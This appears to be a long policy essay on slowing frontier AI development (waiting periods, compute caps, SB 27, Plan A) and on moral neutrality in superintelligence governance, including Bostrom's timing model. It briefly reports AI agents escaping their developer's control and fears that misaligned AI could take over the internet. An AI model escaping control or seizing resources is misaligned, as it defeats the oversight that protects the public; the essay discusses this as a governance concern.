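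Laws passed in haste are often flawed. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The National Security Agency later relied on one section of it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, which few of the legislators who voted for it had expected. Several of the Act's surveillance powers were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept extending them, and the last ones did not lapse until 2020.

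Emergency powers can last even longer. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's consent. After a Supreme Court ruling in 1983 invalidated that procedure, Congress replaced it with one that the president can veto, so ending an emergency against a president's wishes takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Emergency powers over AI would be safer if they expired unless the legislature voted to keep them.

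A president could also use the power to stop a training run within hours to punish a hostile company or favour a friendly one. In his earlier policy essay, Amodei proposes limiting the power to block a model to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He also asks for safeguards against political favouritism. Such limits make abuse harder, but they might leave the regulator without authority over an unlisted danger.

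### Rules for an unfamiliar technology

Bostrom and colleagues also want policymakers to understand the technology, reason from first principles and keep their rules adaptable. Governments normally learn from precedent and from their own mistakes. Both work poorly when the technology has no close precedent and new models arrive before anyone has finished studying the previous ones.

Amodei describes how Anthropic faced this difficulty in 2023 and 2024. The company expected AI to become dangerous but didn't know in what form, and it feared that an early law would impose pointless paperwork and miss the real risks. It therefore supported transparency rules first, so that legislators could use what companies disclosed to write better laws later. That was reasonable at the time, but Amodei now worries that governments' first serious measures are at least a year behind the technology, a delay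 caused by waiting for evidence.

Technical understanding matters most in the details of a law. A California bill from December 2026, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27), would restrict how developers use models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* but point out that training methods are improving quickly. A new model just under the threshold can probably outperform the older, larger ones that the bill would still let developers use, so a company could avoid the rule by doing its research with small models.

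A regulator with the power to change the threshold could fix this in weeks. But legislators give up some control when they delegate, and companies find it harder to plan around rules that may change. In the United States, the statute would have to grant the power clearly, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges may not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

### Proposals to slow development in 2026

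Most of this year's proposals use the word *pacing*. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes it as choosing how fast AI development proceeds, whereas a pause would stop development, which might then resume in worse conditions. Leicht complains that nobody has settled how pacing would work, so opponents can attack things its supporters don't want.

On 28 July, staff at the leading laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on methods and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *How to pace the US frontier*. More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The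 request is for the means to slow down if this becomes necessary, so people could sign whether or not they thought it was necessary yet. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, saying in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

**Plan A.** The AI Futures Project had published a much more ambitious proposal, *AI 2040*, on 9 July. In its scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say in their announcement that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030 in this scenario, and that the plan is a recommendation, not a prediction. Larsen told Axios that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (Axios' *First look*).

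Under Kokotajlo's Plan A, developers would keep their model weights secret but publish all their AI research so that outsiders could check each company's work. Dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the leaders, and none could gain much by racing in secret. The great powers would also enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", which resembles the threats of sabotage in MAIM but is part of an agreement.

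Openness makes cheating easier to notice, but it also makes leaving the deal more attractive, since a country that left would keep everyone else's published methods. The 2029 date is another weakness, because the deal would come too late if AI can take over AI research in 2027, as the same group now thinks likely. Lifland and colleagues therefore suggest starting with American regulation and extending it abroad.

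Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a slowdown made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's escaped agents had shown what a badly aligned group of systems might do (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over the whole internet. He wrote in September that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

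Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into an outline for legislation on 30 November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describe its five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents |
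| Testing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with a government power to block releases, internal use and training |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts with roughly the access of an employee |
| Speed limit | A waiting period before a much more capable model may help to improve later ones |
| Pacing | Capability thresholds that a company may not pass without matching gains in safety and security |

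Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the shorter wait to pressure from investors. During those 14 days, Anthropic's staff may still use the new model for safety and security work. Anthropic also delayed training its next model from November until at least January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay and that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. He opposes stopping AI development altogether, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

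### How much time a wait would buy

Suppose four generations of models each have to wait before helping to build the next. If all research stopped during the waits, a 60-day rule would add 240 days in total and a 90-day rule would add 360. Even 360 days is less than a third of the 1,198 days the EU needed for the AI Act.

Research wouldn't stop, though, because developers could keep using their previous model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the rule in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The developers' previous AI model is only slightly weaker than the new one, so the delay is much shorter than the simple multiplication suggests.

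| Measure | Estimated delay to rapid AI progress or superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | 126 days |
| Limit of 15% on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About 1 year |
| Plan A | 10 years |

The third row comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). In its example, a company that spends 64% of its computing power on making models more capable would move most of it to serving customers and to safety research. Larsen and Dean think even a year is probably too little time to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use that time to agree on something more lasting. All four figures come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they depend on its assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up research.

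A waiting period has more effect as progress gets faster. If models arrive every 150 days, a 60-day wait adds at most 40% to the time between them. If they arrived every 15 days, the same wait would make that time up to five times as long. A 60-day wait also limits how often one model can help build the next to about six times a year, and a 90-day wait limits it to about four. A regulator that reviewed models yearly would still fall behind, but one that reviewed them quarterly might keep up.

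Of these measures, only Plan A gives a legislature time to write laws from scratch. The others give regulators time to use powers they already have, so slowing development works best in a country that has also made its government faster.

### A trigger agreed in advance

SB 27 would combine a waiting period with a limit on the share of computing power that a developer may use for frontier research. Both would begin on 1 April 2027 for developers that have spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year, though the bill doesn't yet set the length of the wait or the size of the limit. Lifland and colleagues like the combination because the limit slows research at once and the wait has more effect after AI has taken over the research.

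A fixed start date for a law is simple, but it doesn't account for how fast AI is developing. A law could instead take effect when a specified condition is met. The numbers in this design are invented for illustration.

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Evaluators inside each company | Every month they report how much AI has speeded up research, using a method fixed in advance |
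| Trigger | Nobody has to decide | The reported speed-up passes twice the earlier pace |
| Confirm | The regulator | It has 10 days to reject the finding, and if it does nothing the restrictions start |
| Restrict | The company | It limits capabilities research to 15% of its computing power and waits 90 days before using new models for research |
| Appeal | A court | The company can challenge the finding but has to comply in the meantime |
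| End | The legislature | The restrictions expire after 180 days unless it votes to extend them |

Legislators would settle the hard political question before they knew which company it would affect. The restrictions would take effect even if a regulator was too slow or too frightened to act, and a government that enjoyed its new powers would have to act to keep them.

Measurement is the weakest part of the design. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so the choice of method would have decided whether a trigger set at two was met. Fixing the method in advance removes that dispute, but companies would then know exactly which number to keep down. The design is also too slow for the most extreme case. Forty days could pass between the event and the restrictions, and if new models arrived every 15 days, two more might exist by then.

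Companies could also break the rules secretly. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, observes that developers can evade nearly any limit on research by using computers that nobody monitors. Auditors therefore need to know how a company uses all its chips, even if the rule concerns only waiting periods. SB 27 wouldn't require independent checks of the companies' figures until October 2028, 18 months after its limits begin. It might also let a startup do the restricted research with a large developer's model, and the results could then reach the developer.

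### Objections and replies

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants regulation but objects to letting Anthropic set the terms, because the company was winning the race when it asked everybody to slow down. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

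The suspicion is reasonable, and embedded evaluators would be less of a burden for Anthropic than for its rivals because Anthropic already has them. But parts of the plan are odd choices for a company seeking protection. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei insisting that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with a federal law shouldn't protect a company from being sued. A waiting period would also hurt the leading company most, because it has the best model to hold back. Legislators could reduce the danger of regulatory capture by choosing the thresholds and evaluators themselves.

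Critics on the other side think the plan is far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines six more generations before AI reaches a critical level, so the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, and therefore needs an international deal. He would pause research now and negotiate from that starting point.

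The size of that lead is also the main argument against slowing down alone. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Four 90-day waits would use up the whole lead if all research stopped during them. On Gould and Bostock's estimate, a 60-day rule would use up about four months of the lead.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the more important advantage is computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. As AI takes over research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers, so it could speed up again if it had to. Lifland and colleagues add that Chinese companies learn from American models by copying their outputs or stealing their methods, and would have less to copy if American progress slowed. Both replies are good for a delay of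 months but weaker for a delay of years, in which China could build more chips. Parrack's reply also depends on export controls, which might fail.

Slower development would also postpone any benefits. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But a delay of 126 days is short compared with the seven to eight years a new drug typically spends in the approval process. A government that slowed frontier AI and made drug approval a year faster could still bring many cures forward. Those cures would not help people who die in the meantime, and whether a lower risk for everyone justifies that loss is a moral question.

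Any federal law also has to get past the president. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to regulate AI, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate. California could act sooner. An April start for SB 27 would be extremely fast for a legislature, but it would come a month before Kokotajlo's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher.

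## Whether the framework should be neutral between moral and political theories

Two people in the debate about pacing can agree on every date and probability and still disagree about whether to wait, because one cares more about patients who need cures and the other about the survival of humanity. Bostrom and colleagues hoped to advise both without deciding who was right, so they asked only how superintelligence should shift each person's existing view. This approach is a form of *neutrality*, which means not relying on the truth of any one contested moral or political theory.

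### Neutral about what?

A government is neutral in its **reasons** if it can defend a policy without assuming that a particular theory is correct. A ban on home-made bioweapons easily meets this standard, since Catholics, utilitarians and libertarians all have reasons to support it.

A policy is neutral in its **effects** if it makes no way of life harder to follow than any other. Hardly any policy achieves this. A government might promote AI for reasons almost everyone shares, such as better medicine, and still leave no place for a furniture maker who takes pride in being needed. John Rawls, the best-known defender of neutral reasons, thought neutral effects were impossible in practice.

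Neutrality between interests means not favouring one actor's wealth or power over another's. A mediator in a border dispute needs this kind of neutrality even if both sides have the same moral outlook.

In their 2018 paper, Bostrom and colleagues say they want to be "somewhat neutral" between commonly held moral views, ideologies and the "private interests amongst influential actors". Their neutrality is indeed only partial, because they start from an ideal of an inclusive future that fulfils humanity's potential and shows consideration for beings of all kinds. That ideal excludes anyone who cares only about one nation. So does their universalizability test, which rules out advice that a country would want only for itself.

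The phrase "influential actors" is more troubling, because it leaves out most of the people who would bear the risk. The girl in Azerbaijan counts only if someone with influence cares about fairness to her. Future generations and digital minds can't influence anything before they exist. Agreements among the powerful have a poor record of protecting outsiders. The delegates who wrote the American constitution in 1787 compromised over slavery by protecting the import of enslaved people until 1808 and counting three-fifths of the enslaved population toward each state's seats in Congress. The compromise was fairly neutral between the states, but the enslaved people had no say in it.

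Bostrom and colleagues do have a practical reason for the phrase, since advice that no powerful actor will follow has no effect. But being feasible doesn't make the resulting agreement fair.

### The case for neutrality

Governments that wait for philosophers to agree about equality and liberty are unlikely to act before superintelligence arrives. Philosophers have argued about both for more than two thousand years, and superintelligence may arrive within a few years.

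Rivals also have to cooperate, and neither the United States nor China would sign a treaty based on the other's political doctrines. Both can want to avoid losing control of AI, so a treaty limited to that aim has a better chance of being signed.

Neutral advice is useful even to someone acting alone, if they are morally uncertain. An official who thinks one theory is 60% likely to be right and another 40% likely has good reason to look for policies that do well on both.

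The state forces everyone to obey its laws, so Rawls thought that respect for citizens requires officials to justify the most basic ones with *public reasons*, which all reasonable citizens could accept whatever their religion or philosophy. An official could oppose delaying AI because more people would die of cancer in the meantime, but not because God wants humans to build their successors. (Rost's worry about reasons that no citizen could understand is a separate problem.) Rawls hoped for an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different worldviews support the same principles of justice, each for their own reasons.

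The legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that people can cooperate with even less agreement than this. In an *incompletely theorized agreement*, they accept a particular result without agreeing on the theory behind it. Judges who disagree about why free speech matters can still agree that a newspaper should win its case. Supporters of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights agreed on a list of rights in much the same way.

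Maas and Stix (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, apply Sunstein's idea to AI policy, where some researchers concentrate on present harms such as biased algorithms and others on much more advanced future systems. Both groups might support limits on publishing dangerous AI research, one because it fears criminal use and the other because it fears where the research will eventually lead. Both might also oppose tools that let a government shape what its citizens believe, one because it objects to the manipulation itself and the other because it worries that a regime could make its values permanent.

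Maas and Stix think unity helps experts influence policy. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s focused on a few concrete, shared goals and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in 2003 and may have lost influence as a result. Two examples can't prove much, but the mechanism is plausible, since politicians can easily ignore experts who contradict one another.

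They recommend such agreements when a theoretical dispute looks intractable and action is urgent, and superintelligence seems to meet both conditions. They also admit that the agreements can be brittle. Suppose both groups support limits on publication, and a company then offers to share its best model with only three governments. The offer may satisfy the group that feared criminals, but it will alarm the group that feared permanent regimes. Neither group would have expected this disagreement, because they never discussed their reasons for supporting the limits.

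A more common failure is agreeing on something too vague to act on, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". Maas and Stix recommend agreeing on concrete policies instead, such as a certificate that requires specified safety tests. Their advice is a problem for the 2018 framework, because a desideratum like continuity is closer to a vague principle than to a concrete policy.

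### Agreeing on the direction but not the choice

Suppose a government must choose between two proposals. Proposal A scores 9 out of 10 on safety and 3 on continuity. Proposal B scores 6 on safety and 8 on continuity. Ana, Ben and Carla each multiply every score by the weight they give that aim, then add the results for each proposal. After learning about the risks of superintelligence, all three raise their weight on safety by 2, as the framework recommends.

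| Person | Weights (safety, continuity) | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, before | 5, 2 | 51 | 46 | A |
| Ana, after | 7, 2 | 69 | 58 | A |
| Ben, before | 1, 6 | 27 | 54 | B |
| Ben, after | 3, 6 | 45 | 66 | B |
| Carla, before | 4, 3 | 45 | 48 | B |
| Carla, after | 6, 3 | 63 | 60 | A |

Ana and Ben accept the same advice and shift their weights in the same direction by the same amount, but still disagree about what to do. A is 3 points better on safety and 5 points worse on continuity, so a person should choose it only if their weight on safety is more than five-thirds of their weight on continuity. Ben's weight on safety would have to exceed 10, and the framework gives him no reason to raise it that far.

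The advice does change Carla's mind, because she was close to the dividing line. If many people are like her, shifting them all in the same direction could decide an election. All three would also reject a proposal that scored 5 on safety and 7 on continuity, because B is better on both.

Ana and Ben could also look for a compromise. A proposal that scored 8 on safety and 6 on continuity would be worth 68 to Ana, 1 point less than her favourite, and 60 to Ben, 6 points less than his. To find it, negotiators would have to know how much weight Ana and Ben each give to each aim, and the vector field approach leaves those weights unspecified.

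The example assumes that everyone agrees on the scores, but someone who wants people to keep their incomes would score the same proposal differently on continuity from someone who wants people to keep their property.

### When even the direction differs

Bostrom's later work contains a clear case in which two moral views support opposite conclusions. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) takes a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Critics of AI often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it, because everyone alive today will otherwise die eventually, and about 170,000 people die every day.

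The simplest version of the model has only two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If it goes well, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which is about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more expected years of life when:

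(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%, which is still far more risk than most people would take.

Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. Each year of waiting costs lives, since about one person in forty dies, but it also lowers the risk of the launch. Rearranging Bostrom's solution gives the level of risk at which people should stop waiting:

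acceptable risk = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is how fast safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the acceptable risk is 0.0243 ÷ 0.130, or 19%. A risk that starts at 50% would take about nine years to fall to that level.

A view that counts all future generations equally gives a very different answer, because the deaths of people now alive, though they matter no less, are a tiny part of the total. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the reachable universe could support roughly 10³⁵ human lives. The main reason not to wait is therefore that something else might wipe out humanity first. If h is the yearly chance of that happening, the acceptable risk becomes h ÷ (h + r). The table assumes a starting risk of 50% and, for illustration, sets h at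 0.1%.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Counting existing people only | Counting all future generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now, at 50% risk | Wait 170 years, launch at 9% |
| 5% | Wait 9 years, launch at 32% | Wait 64 years, launch at 2% |
| 10% | Wait 9 years, launch at 19% | Wait 38 years, launch at 0.9% |
| 50% | Wait 4 years, launch at 3% | Wait 8 years, launch at 0.1% |

If safety improves by only 1% a year, the person-affecting view implies launching superintelligent AI immediately, even with a 50% chance of human extinction. The other view implies waiting until after everyone now alive has died. A general instruction to be more willing or less willing to wait than usual therefore couldn't suit both views.

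The two views differ less when safety work goes quickly. Bostrom expects this to happen just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then test the actual system. He therefore suggests hurrying to that point and then pausing for months or a few years ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). People who count future generations would object to the hurry but welcome the pause. If the risk at that stage started above about 4% and halved each year, both views would support waiting at least 90 days, the longest wait that Amodei recommends.

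Bostrom also considers a version that values each extra year of life a little less than the one before, since few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. This leads to longer waits but doesn't overturn the general result. Discounting the future usually lengthens the wait too, unless life after superintelligence would be so much better that impatient people want it sooner.

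Existing people also have conflicting interests. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom argues that a government that prioritises the worst off should launch superintelligence earlier. But this depends on who counts as worst off. If a life is complete at about 70, a child who might die in a disaster has more to lose than a pensioner, and the same concern for the worst off favours delay. Bostrom rejects the idea that a life is complete at that age, arguing that extra years seem less valuable in old age because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, though it doesn't settle how to weigh their claims against a child's.

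### What critics of the timing model say

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects most strongly to leaving out future generations, which Bostrom's earlier work did much to make central to the debate. By the same reasoning, people in 1900 should have accepted a high risk of extinction in exchange for very long lives, although nobody alive today would have had a say.

Bostrom has replied to critics that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more complicated correct view and is worth studying separately. He has also pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in thousands of years. But valuing future people less is very different from giving them no weight. Most voters would surely think it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they lived out their own lives in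 comfort.

Working out what follows from one moral view is normal in philosophy, and Bostrom says near the start and again in the conclusion that he restricts himself to one. The comparison with surgery is still misleading for anyone who cares about later generations, because a patient's death in surgery doesn't prevent all future generations from existing.

Häggström also objects that the calculation measures well-being and leaves out most of what people want. He expects that the average person would reject even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning consent, and thinks developers should have the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom has answered a similar complaint by saying that an analyst can work out the consequences of each option whoever makes the decision, just as a patient wants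 to know the odds before agreeing to an operation. The answer is reasonable, but it makes the model an aid to voters, who might well choose a longer delay than the one that is optimal in the model.

The model also has the odd implication that a 32% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 32% of people, because Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk of disaster could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Most people would consider it monstrous to kill nearly a third of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because it could leave no survivors to have children. Bostrom has replied that killing people at random may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes. Both points are sensible,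 but they rely on moral principles that the model leaves out.

Two practical assumptions also favour haste. The first is that people won't live longer without superintelligence, though ordinary medicine might extend their lives. If it gave the average person 80 more years instead of 40, the acceptable risk in the 10% row would fall from 19% to 10%. Bostrom tests what happens if death rates fall, and finds that this favours longer pauses, but doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is. The second assumption is that death is the worst possible outcome, which would be wrong if a badly controlled superintelligence, or a dictator who controlled it, could make people's lives worse than death.

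Bostrom says the analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy, partly because real pauses can go badly. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, push AI development into military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban. These dangers matter on almost any moral view, so they are the most neutral part of the paper.

### Digital minds and central power

Bostrom's model also sets aside digital minds with moral status, as too exotic to include. This simplification is reasonable but not neutral. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the reachable universe could support 10⁵⁸ or more digital minds, at least 10²³ times their estimate for biological humans. Someone who counts digital minds as much as humans will think nearly everything at stake depends on how digital lives go.

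A legislature can't stay out of the dispute over whether software can suffer, because doing nothing leaves digital minds as property that their owners may copy or delete. A neutral policy would need support from people on both sides. One candidate is Hoel and Aguirre's proposal to build AI with as little capacity for consciousness as possible, which people who worry about digital suffering could also support. But it would not satisfy someone who thinks a universe full of happy digital minds would be the best possible future, and no policy is neutral between that view and Hoel and Aguirre's.

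Central power raises a similar problem. Conditional stabilization allows a world authority or global surveillance only if nothing less would prevent a catastrophe. Someone who believes that constant surveillance is wrong whatever it prevents won't accept it even on that condition, though the condition can make the policy sound acceptable to everyone. For that person, a greater risk of catastrophe is only a reason to look harder for other remedies.

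Neutrality between interests fails here too, because somebody has to run a world authority. The United States and China would each find such an authority much more attractive if they expected to run it. Giving both a veto would treat them equally, but it would put every other country in a weaker position.

### Whether a state should try to be neutral

Some philosophers think the state should help people to live well, which requires a view about what a good life is. Joseph Raz argued that personal autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue worthwhile things, so governments may encourage valuable ways of life and discourage empty ones. This argument could become more persuasive if machines did nearly all the work and people had decades of free time. A strictly neutral government would pay everyone an income and let them decide how to spend their time. Companies would not have to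 be neutral, and might offer AI companions and entertainment designed to be hard to stop using. Raz's followers could reasonably say that a government that refused to support music, sport or friendship would in effect be leaving that decision to those companies.

Superintelligence would also make it far easier for a state to impose its view of the good. A government with a superhumanly persuasive AI could convert almost everyone to that view, and obedient machines could keep its policy in force for centuries after the reasons for it had been forgotten. Funding concert halls would be much safer than using AI to change what people want, because people can ignore a concert hall and a later government can close it.

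Others object that neutrality favours people who already have power. Iris Marion Young argued in 1990 that claims of impartiality can make the outlook of a privileged group look like everybody's. The vector field approach is open to this criticism because it starts from each person's present view. People who have grown up being told that poverty is natural may give little weight to equality, and the approach would adjust that weight without accounting for how they came by it.

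One answer is to widen the group whose views count, from influential actors to everyone who bears the risk. This would be fairer, but the larger group would agree on less. The leading AI companies might all accept a deal that lets them keep most of the profits, but eight billion people would probably want a larger share than that deal would leave them.

### Four ways to decide

If neutral advice can't settle a question, governments still have to answer it somehow. There are four main alternatives.

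| Approach | What it can decide | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Argue openly for one theory | Almost anything, including when to launch | Why people who reject the theory should accept the result |
| Analyse several theories side by side | Which moral disagreements affect the choice | What to do when they do affect it |
| Give theories votes in a "moral parliament" | A compromise between the theories | How many votes each theory should get |
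| Stay neutral on aims but fix minimum rights | Which policies to rule out | How to choose among the rest |

Arguing for one theory has the advantage of honesty, because readers can see the premises and attack them. A government that counted all future generations equally could use the timing formula to choose a launch date, if it knew the risks. But it would have to impose that date on people who wanted to live long enough to benefit, and its rivals abroad would have no reason to adopt it.

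The timing table compares the theories side by side. If safety improves by 1% a year, the dispute about future generations changes the recommended wait by 170 years. If safety improves by 50% a year, it changes the wait by only about four years, and officials would do better to debate the rate of progress than the philosophy. Bostrom and colleagues chose not to work through theories one at a time, but when theories imply different directions for policy, a side-by-side comparison is more informative than looking for a single direction.

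A **moral parliament** is a way of acting under moral uncertainty that Bostrom outlined in 2009, in work with the philosopher Toby Ord. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how likely you think the theory is to be true. The delegates bargain and then vote. To stop a theory with 51% of the seats from winning everything, they bargain as though a lottery would decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes.

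Suppose the person-affecting view has 60% of the seats and the view that counts all future generations has 40%. AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, as before.

| Option | Expected years of life for people now alive | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| Wait 9 years | 909 | 80% |
| Wait 38 years | 561 | 95% |
| A 60–40 lottery between them | 770 | 86% |
| Wait 20 years | 813 | 92% |

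Both groups of delegates should prefer a 20-year wait to the lottery. Compared with a nine-year wait, it shortens existing people's life expectancy by about a tenth and provides more than three-quarters of the extra safety that the other group could hope for. The parliament also stops a theory from dominating just because it assigns higher stakes. If you thought a theory that counts 10⁵⁸ digital minds was only 1% likely to be true, it would get 1% of the seats, whereas in an ordinary expected-value calculation it could outweigh every other consideration.

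Bostrom and colleagues mention the parliament only briefly, as one reason for a rich society to give a small share of its resources to neglected values that take little to satisfy. It works best for one person or organisation that is unsure what to believe. Using it for a treaty would be harder, because the United States and China would first have to agree on how many seats each theory deserved, and each would want more for the theories it favoured. Some delegates would also refuse to bargain. For example, a delegate who thinks it is always wrong to expose people to mortal danger without their consent wouldn't give up that principle in exchange for a longer wait.

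**Minimum rights** deal with some of these absolute objections by removing certain options before bargaining starts. Bostrom and colleagues suggest people should keep a decent amount of control over their own lives, perhaps through inalienable rights, and cite international agreement as support. That agreement is only partial, since China has not ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights and the United States has not ratified the one on economic and social rights. However, lawyers generally agree that no state may ever practise slavery, torture or genocide, whatever treaties it has signed.

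That short list would rule out some of the worst things a government could do with superintelligence, and countries could accept it for different reasons. But it would not settle the choice between Ana's proposal and Ben's if both complied with it, and it leaves open whether the ban on slavery covers digital minds. A longer list could settle more questions but would be less neutral. If it included a right not to face a serious risk of death without consenting to it, nobody could launch a dangerous superintelligence if even one person objected. Häggström considers that too strict, so he asks for the consent of a majority.
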